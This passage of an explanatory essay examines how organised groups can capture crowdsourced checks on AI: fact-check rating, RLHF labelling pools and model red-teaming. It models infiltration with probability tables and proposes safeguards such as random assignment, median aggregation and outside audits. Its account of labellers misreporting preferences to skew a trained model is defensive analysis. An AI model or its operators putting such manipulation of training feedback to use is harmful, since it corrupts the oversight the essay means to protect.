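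Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system that lets a tester fill in one form and send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases. This would make it harder for one company to bury a report, because others would have a copy. Several organisations have committed to connecting to the system, but the researchers have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system. A flood of false reports would reach many recipients at once.

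OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, and 9 of the 49 experts consulted worked for AI developers. This involvement makes the companies more likely to accept reports submitted through it, but it also gave them a chance to keep awkward questions off the form. The result doesn't suggest that they did, since FLARE-AI accepts reports of every kind of fault, unlike the companies' own bounty programmes.

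### Finding out what the testers missed

When five accounts voted down notes in the British election, outsiders could see the notes and the ratings. Red-teaming has no equivalent record, because nobody has a complete list of a model's faults. If a red-teaming report contains nothing about elections, the model may handle them well, the testers may not have looked, or the judges may have rejected the testers' findings.

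A written standard helps a little. Organisers of the 2024 DEF CON exercise asked for flaws that the model card, a document describing what a model should do, did not mention (CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*). Judges could compare each finding with the card, but this could not reveal flaws that nobody had submitted. In the third exercise in the series, organisers are offering bounties for showing that the tests used to evaluate models are incomplete or wrong (AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*). That could expose gaps in a developer's own testing, though testers may still overlook the same subjects.

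A stronger check would be to have two independently recruited groups test the same model, then use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults it has. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. The faults that both groups find correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

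Suppose group A finds 30 faults in a model's medical advice and group B finds 24, and 18 of these faults appear on both lists. Group A has found three quarters of the faults B found, so it has probably found about three quarters of all the faults. The estimated total is therefore 30 ÷ 0.75, or 40. Between them the groups found 36, so about four remain. The second row shows the same calculation for answers about elections.

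| Subject | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Share of B's faults that A found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 30 | 24 | 18 | 75% | 40 |
| Elections | 4 | 24 | 3 | 12.5% | 32 |

Group B's findings show that group A missed most of the model's faults on elections, although group A's report alone would suggest that the model handles them well. The contrast with medical advice is too large to put down to chance, but it does not prove that anyone steered group A, which may simply have had more doctors. An investigator would next look at the group's instructions, its invitations and the reports its judges rejected, so the organisers would have to keep failed and rejected attempts as well as accepted findings.

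The calculation assumes that all faults are about equally easy to find, but both groups will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The groups also need different funders, recruiters and judges, and they should submit their findings to a third party before seeing each other's. If one developer paid for both groups and told both to avoid elections, the comparison would not show that they had missed faults there.

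Singapore's 2026 challenge came close to such a design. Fourteen separately nominated teams attempted the same seven tasks in English, but they did not all use the same underlying model, and the same organisers set every task. A developer or regulator could start smaller, for example with a second group of 20 people who test only the two or three subjects on which the sponsor has the most to lose.

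## Which safeguards work, and what they cost

A second, independent group of red-teamers can show what the first one missed, but it roughly doubles the cost of the test. Other safeguards against capture have drawbacks too, often lost contributors or slower decisions rather than expense, and each stops only some ways of gaining control.

### The price of an identity

X asks contributors to Community Notes for a verified phone number, which is cheap to fake. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get a false account past a text-message check. In the year to July 2025 the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. The worldwide average for X was $0.10. At that price, it would cost about $5,700 to verify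 57,000 accounts, or about 5 per cent of the number of people who have rated a Community Note. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked only 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Even so, a phone check deters casual cheats much better than it deters an organisation with a budget.

Stricter checks also drive away honest people. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require a free account, with no real name needed. On a typical wiki, edits that others later undid fell from 44 to 10 a week, but edits that survived fell from 617 to 409. The wiki lost about six good edits for every bad one it avoided. Even people who already had accounts edited less. The estimates cover only the weeks around the change, on wikis whose administrators had a say in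 it, so other projects might lose more or less. A passport check would presumably put off more people than a free username does.

Requiring contributors to prove their identity would also exclude some of the people a project most needs. A Wikipedia editor in a country that imprisons editors risks far more by handing over a passport than a paid campaigner does. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a way round this. An issuer would check that someone is a real person and give them a single credential, which they could use to open accounts under a different pseudonym on each site. Neither the issuer nor the sites could link the pseudonyms, even by comparing records.

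The proposal limits people to one credential per issuer, so someone who can satisfy five issuers may obtain five. Owners can also lend or sell their credentials, although regular renewal makes this harder. A government that issued credentials might force sites to hand over their records, and according to the proposal, a fully private system would have to withstand this.

Asking members to vouch for one another is gentler but proves less. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that friends can confirm that someone is a good electrician because they have seen the work, but can't confirm that the person has no second identity, since they can't observe its absence.

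Some projects can ask members for less personal information. The OpenStreetMap Foundation lets associate members vote for its board after giving a name or username and a country, while normal members must give their full name and home address. Only other members can inspect the register of associates, so it is hidden from the general public but not from an organised interest whose people have joined.

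### Waiting periods, disclosure and employer limits

Waiting periods are the least burdensome defence against packing, but they do almost nothing against slow infiltration. If an organiser plans to spend five years gaining a majority, the OpenStreetMap Foundation's 90-day rule delays them by only three months.

Disclosure of interests helps members weigh an argument and notice when several speakers share an employer or client. But it depends on members being honest and on the body asking about the right relationships. Scientific conferences, for instance, routinely stop researchers from reviewing papers by their colleagues and co-authors. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) describes researchers who get round this by recruiting strangers in public chat groups. The two researchers ask to review each other's papers and promise each other high scores. Because they have never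 worked together, a conflict-of-interest check does not flag them.

A limit on the votes that one employer's staff may cast would have dealt with the 100 sign-ups from GlobalLogic. It would not have helped in Sweden, where Microsoft's partners were separate companies. To cover that case, the rule would have to treat firms that depend on the same company as one voter, and members would argue about which firms those were. A limit can also be unfair to a hobbyist who has mapped for ten years and loses a vote because colleagues joined first.

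The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Application form for active OpenStreetMap contributor membership (non-mapping)* requires that nobody paid the applicant to do the work in order to get the free membership. The rule doesn't burden hobbyists, but the foundation can do little to check applicants' answers.

### Choosing judges by lot

Random assignment means choosing by lot who judges an item, so that nobody can choose what to judge. Suppose a body gives each decision to a panel of 11 people, drawn at random from a large pool, and a simple majority decides. If a share *p* of the pool is organised, the chance that organised members hold at least six of the 11 seats is the sum, for *k* from 6 to 11, of

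C(11, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*)

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 11.

| Organised share of the pool | One random panel with an organised majority | The same, after vetoes among three panels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | less than 0.001% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 8% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 25% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column adds a veto procedure discussed in *Adversarial Selection* (2026). The organiser draws several random panels, and each side strikes out the ones it likes least, which leaves the middle one. With three panels and one veto per side, the organised side gets its way only if it controls at least two panels. This cuts the risk considerably when the organised share is small, but the honest side has to know who the organised members are, and successful infiltrators are hard to identify.

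The table assumes that a group needs its own members in a majority of the seats to win. If honest panellists are evenly divided, a group with a tenth of the pool raises its chance of winning from 50 to 63 per cent. A group also gains seats when others decline to serve. If every organised member accepts but half of the honest people are too busy, a group with 20 per cent of the pool will fill a third of the seats. A group with 30 per cent of the pool that can resubmit the same question nine times has a better than even chance of getting a favourable panel at least once, so a body needs a rule against resubmitting a question to get a different answer.

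Xing and Brian tested random assignment on a simulated conference. Their most sophisticated colluders hid their requests among innocent ones, formed rings instead of pairs and made their expertise appear to match their partners' papers. When the conference had no defence, these colluders got 67 per cent of the assignments they wanted. Limiting the probability of any particular match cut that to 31 per cent. It also made reviewers' papers suit them 3.2 per cent less well, compared with losses of 5 to 15 per cent in earlier studies. A rule against two people reviewing each other's papers barely affected these colluders. The best detector Xing and Brian tried scored only 0.32 on a scale where 1 means finding every colluder without a false alarm.

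Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other. A reviewer who has already received a partner's paper gains nothing from inflating its score, because the partner decides separately about the reviewer's own paper. The arrangement survives only if partners can punish cheating. When assignments are predictable, a reviewer can infer that a partner who repeatedly fails to get the reviewer's paper never asked for it, but under random assignment the partner may just have been unlucky. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the limit on matches, since colluders won't doubt each other unless they know assignment is random.

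These results come from a simulation, because no conference releases the data needed for a direct test. The drawbacks may also be greater elsewhere. A conference has thousands of experts to choose from, while a small committee on bridge bolts might draw people who know nothing about the subject. Volunteers may also leave if they cannot choose their work.

### When the pool itself changes

The protection in the table lasts only while the organised share of the pool stays low. Suppose a body replaces a share *r* of its members each year and a share *a* of the newcomers are organised. After *t* years, (1 − *r*)^*t* of the original members remain. Everyone else has arrived since, so the organised share of the whole pool is

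*a* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*).

The table shows what happens if a tenth of the members leave each year and 80 per cent of their replacements are organised.

| Years | Organised share of the pool | Random panels of 11 with an organised majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 22% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 52% | 56% |

In a society of 1,000 members, this would take 80 recruits a year, or fewer than two a week. For the first three years, the panels would look almost perfectly safe. After ten years, the infiltrators would hold a majority on most panels without breaking any selection rule. Increasing the panels from 11 seats to 101 would then make matters worse, giving the infiltrators a majority about two times in three.

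Random assignment prevents targeting, but it doesn't stop the pool's membership from changing, so a body that relies on it also has to watch who joins. Recruiting honest newcomers helps a great deal. If 40 per cent of newcomers were organised, instead of 80 per cent, organised members would make up 26 per cent of the pool after ten years and control about 4 per cent of panels.

The model assumes that the pool starts with no organised members and keeps the same size, that the two rates stay constant, and that everyone is equally likely to leave. It also assumes that nobody changes sides, nobody expels the infiltrators, and the infiltrators always vote together. Some of these assumptions overstate the organiser's influence, since real allies quarrel and lose interest. Assuming that everyone is equally likely to leave may understate it, because people with a salary or a cause might stay longer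 than ordinary volunteers. If organised members never left at all, their share after ten years would be 57 per cent instead of 52, and it would keep rising towards 100 per cent instead of levelling off at 80.

Paid labelling pools can change much faster than this. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2017), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, surveyed 40,000 people on Amazon's former task marketplace over 28 months. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) cites their estimate that half of the workers left within 12 to 18 months, or 37 to 50 per cent a year. At that rate, if an organiser supplied 80 per cent of newcomers, its recruits would make up half of the pool in about a year and a half to two years. This would take at least 30,000 recruits a year in a pool of 100,000, but only 60 to 80 a year in a specialist pool of 200 doctors with the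 same turnover.

Fixed terms for office-holders involve a similar trade-off. They force an entrenched group to keep winning elections, and staggering them prevents a group from taking every seat at once. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *OSM Foundation board elections 2025* (2025) announced a vote for at least three of the seven board seats. Board members typically serve two years. A faction that won only three seats would need one ally for a majority.

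But faster turnover also speeds up infiltration. If a quarter of a pool of judges had to step down each year instead of a tenth, the organised share would reach 61 per cent after five years instead of 33. Recovery would be faster too. Once the body stopped all organised recruitment, an organised share of 52 per cent would fall to 12 per cent in five years, compared with 31 per cent at the slower rate. Short terms therefore suit a body that can attract honest candidates, but one that struggles to fill its posts may end up giving them to organised applicants.

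### Hidden checks and published records

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that hidden test questions can fail when labellers collude. As a rule of thumb, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) says the number of test questions a buyer needs is the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 400 items would get 20.

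Twenty test questions are too few to catch a person who lies about only one subject. If 2 per cent of items concern a particular drug and the buyer picks the test questions at random, there is a two in three chance that none of the 20 will be about it. The buyer could produce more tests cheaply by showing people answers from two models, one of which is known to be better, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests. Each test is new, so nobody can memorise it, but only tests about the drug could expose the lie.

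Whoever sets the checks also gains power over the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing labellers who answered inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A client could try several reasonable filters and keep the one whose results it liked. This is a good reason to let outsiders set some of the checks, and to publish the results with and without the filter. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers' technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all.

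Auditors need individual records as well as totals. In Xing and Brian's simulation, when 5 per cent of reviewers colluded, they pushed 70 honest papers out of the conference. The average quality of accepted papers hardly changed because the replacements were about as good, so no published average would have revealed the fraud.

The same records can help attackers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that labellers can act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers. Public records also let conspirators check on each other, much as authors can tell from the reviews they receive whether a partner kept a promise. If X's public data let group members identify their own ratings to an organiser, the organiser could confirm that they had voted as instructed.

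Delayed publication is a better general safeguard than secrecy, which would also have hidden the five accounts in the British election. Independent auditors could see individual records immediately, and everyone else could see them once the decision was final. The public would learn of problems later and have to trust the auditors in the meantime.

### Who guards the guardians?

Croatian Wikipedia needed outsiders to remove its administrators. But an organised interest can capture an outside body too, and would then have power over every community that body supervises. Identity systems have the same problem, which *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) describes as "Who verifies the verifier?" The paper notes that most systems end up relying on a government or another central institution.

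Requiring two bodies to agree before removing an administrator makes wrongful removals less likely, but it also makes it easier to protect a guilty administrator. Suppose each body has an independent 10 per cent chance of being under hostile control. There would be only a 1 per cent chance that both were hostile and could force a wrongful removal, but a 19 per cent chance that at least one was hostile and could block a justified one. The bodies also have to be independent in practice. As with two-person review of software, a second approval adds little if the first reviewer chose the second.

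The safest outside body can remove people but not choose their successors, whom the local community elects. Its members serve fixed terms and come from several communities. When publishing their evidence would endanger someone, they show it to elected volunteers in confidence. If many local members have left or been blocked, as in the Croatian case, the body may also have to let them back in before the election. Otherwise the remaining voters could elect friends of the people who were removed.

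### Learning methods that resist lying

Developers can also change how their software combines people's answers. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a strategyproof method is possible for RLHF, the usual name for training a model on preference data.

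The existing methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues studied are not strategyproof. In an example adapted from theirs, two labellers choose between two styles of answer. Style A scores ½ for detail and ½ for warmth, while style B scores ¾ for detail and nothing for warmth. The first labeller cares only about detail, and the second only about warmth. If both are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth ¾, so the method picks A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, A's total falls to ½ and B wins. The lie raises the first labeller's satisfaction from ½ to ¾ and reduces the second's from ½ to zero. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, one such labeller can make the result almost worthless to the group.

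They also prove that complete protection can greatly reduce how well a method serves its labellers. With *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten labellers, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must always follow one particular labeller or always choose between the same two options. Either may suit many labellers badly. This is a worst case, and labellers who mostly agree would lose far less.

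In their practical proposal, they accept that labellers will have a small incentive to lie. The software estimates each labeller's preferences separately, and how uncertain each estimate is. For each feature of an answer, such as warmth, it takes the median of the weights labellers give it instead of the average. It then picks the model behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data.

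Using the median score instead of the average limits how far exaggerated scores can move the result. Suppose seven honest labellers rate the importance of safety warnings at 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 out of 100. The average and the median are both 55. If two organised labellers add scores of zero, the average drops to 43 but the median only to 50. Eight zeros would outnumber the honest scores, so the median would drop to zero.

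Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit on how much a labeller can gain by lying. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The outcome also approaches the best possible one as labellers and comparisons increase, but part of the proven limit on its error grows in proportion to the number of labellers. To keep that part constant, a developer that doubled its labellers would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

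The proof assumes that a weighted sum of known features describes each person's preferences, and that the model can adjust every feature independently of the others. Neither condition holds exactly for real language models. The proof also covers only one labeller acting alone, whereas an organised interest is a group.

*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does protect against groups, in the simpler problem of fitting a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to numbers that people report. The method minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors instead of squared ones, and no coalition can lie in a way that helps one member without hurting another. However, its squared error can be up to *d* + 1 times the minimum, where *d* is the number of coefficients, so with ten coefficients it could be 11 times the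 minimum. Huang and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can guarantee a smaller multiple.

Their guarantee does not rule out manipulation by an organised interest. It assumes that each person cares only about the prediction made for them, but a drug company wants to change what a model tells everyone. It also does not cover a company bribing members to accept a result that is worse for them.

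*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that two simple rules are strategyproof, meaning nobody gains by lying about their preferences, if those preferences are weighted sums of features. The first rule takes a separate vote on each question and ignores how strongly people claim to feel. The second picks a labeller at random and follows that person's preferences, so a group that makes up 30 per cent of the pool still gets its way 30 per cent of the time.

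That is arguably a fair share, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a method around a similar idea. The method limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, and the limit depends on the group's share of the population. Standard RLHF has no such limit. If 51 per cent prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, the trained model may always give the first, so a group that shifts two people in a hundred can reverse the outcome.

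Another safeguard is to reward truthful reporting. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) proves that suitable payments can make honesty approximately the best strategy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a method meant to give workers more influence or pay over time if they report truthfully. Both could work well on people who want money. But someone who cares about a single decision might report truthfully for a year to gain influence, then use all of it to sway that decision with a false report.

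These methods have the same limit as random assignment. They make it harder for a minority to gain from exaggerating, but they do not detect when the minority has become a majority. If organised members make up 52 per cent of the labellers, they can set the median just by reporting their real preferences.

### Rules for note rating

The proofs above do not carry over directly to Community Notes. Raters choose which notes to judge, and many rate too few for the software to estimate their preferences well. *Needs More Ratings* points out that nobody has formally established what bridging algorithms guarantee, so researchers have to find out by testing them. The most useful borrowing from the theory is to give more weight to people who did not choose the note. X already checks notes against ratings it has requested, and it could go further with these rules:

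- On disputed posts, invited raters decide. X draws 11 at random from each side of its viewpoint scale, and a note needs six "helpful" ratings on both sides.
- The invitations go to accounts at least six months old, and X reports each year what share of its active raters joined in the past 12 months.
- Independent reviewers classify a sample of notes by political viewpoint, a kind of outside validation that Truong and colleagues call for, so that outsiders can see whether one side's notes have suddenly stopped appearing.
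- X looks for raters who repeatedly reject notes that the reviewers found accurate, instead of relying on whether raters agree with the final verdict.
- Auditors get individual ratings at once, and the public gets them when the note's status locks after two weeks.

Under the first rule, a small group could no longer concentrate its votes on a chosen note, but it would still block some notes. Suppose 70 per cent of honest raters on one side support a note. A majority of eleven such raters would approve it 92 per cent of the time. If a tenth of that side's raters had agreed to reject it, the figure would be 82 per cent. The rule would also slow down corrections, because many invited people would not respond, and a late note reaches fewer readers. X could keep the present system for undisputed posts.

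### Rules for annotation

Labelling companies are better placed to use these methods, because they know their workers and decide who sees what. They could adopt the following rules for subjects on which someone has a strong interest in the answer, such as drugs, elections or the developer's own products:

- Software assigns items at random. Five people label each item, and 11 do so if the first five disagree.
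- No more than a fifth of the labels on a subject come from people whom one agency supplied or who joined in the same three months.
- An outside auditor writes at least a third of the hidden test questions and replaces them regularly.
- The developer trains one reward model in the usual way and another with a median rule, and investigates subjects on which they differ sharply.
- The developer publishes its instructions and its reasons for removing workers, together with the results before and after the removals. Where this would reveal a product plan, an auditor reads them in confidence.

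The second rule guards against slow infiltration by limiting how quickly a new group can gain influence, even if it dominates recruitment. It will sometimes delay a project that needs many specialists at once. Training a second reward model can warn the developer without the median's losses carrying over into the finished product. A difference between the two models does not prove manipulation, because a sincere minority with strong views would also produce one.

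Eleven labels cost nearly four times as much as three, so a developer could afford these rules only for a small part of its data. It would have to list the sensitive subjects in advance. The auditor should have a say in that list, or a developer could leave its own products off it.

### Rules for red-teaming

Strategyproof learning is least useful here. A median can reduce the effect of an exaggerated score, but it can't recover a fault that nobody reported. The rules for red-teaming therefore have to make sure that someone looks in the right places:

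- The organiser draws testers by lot from everyone who passes a basic test, and publishes how many employees or nominees of each developer took part.
- Each tester spends half of the session on a subject assigned at random and the other half on anything they like.
- An outside body plants a few known faults in a test copy of the model, to measure how many the testers find and the judges accept.
- Three judges, drawn at random from people with no tie to the testers or the developer, grade each finding without knowing which model it concerns. The median of their severity scores counts.
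- The outside body receives every submission, including rejected ones, as soon as the tester files it. It can dismiss a judge, and it publishes the report on a fixed date if the organiser does not.

Suppose 100 testers each draw one of 20 subjects at random. On average, five people will examine each subject, and the chance that nobody examines a particular one is 0.6 per cent. If ten of the testers secretly wanted to protect the developer, the draw would assign an average of one of them to every two subjects. If testers chose their own subjects, those ten could claim the two most embarrassing ones for themselves and report nothing.

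Some testers will draw subjects they know little about, and a lawyer may miss a dangerous dose that a nurse would spot. The organiser can reduce this risk by drawing separately within broad fields, so that medical staff test medical subjects, but each pool is then smaller and easier for an interest group to fill with allies. In a field with only eight qualified testers, the group would need just five allies for a majority.
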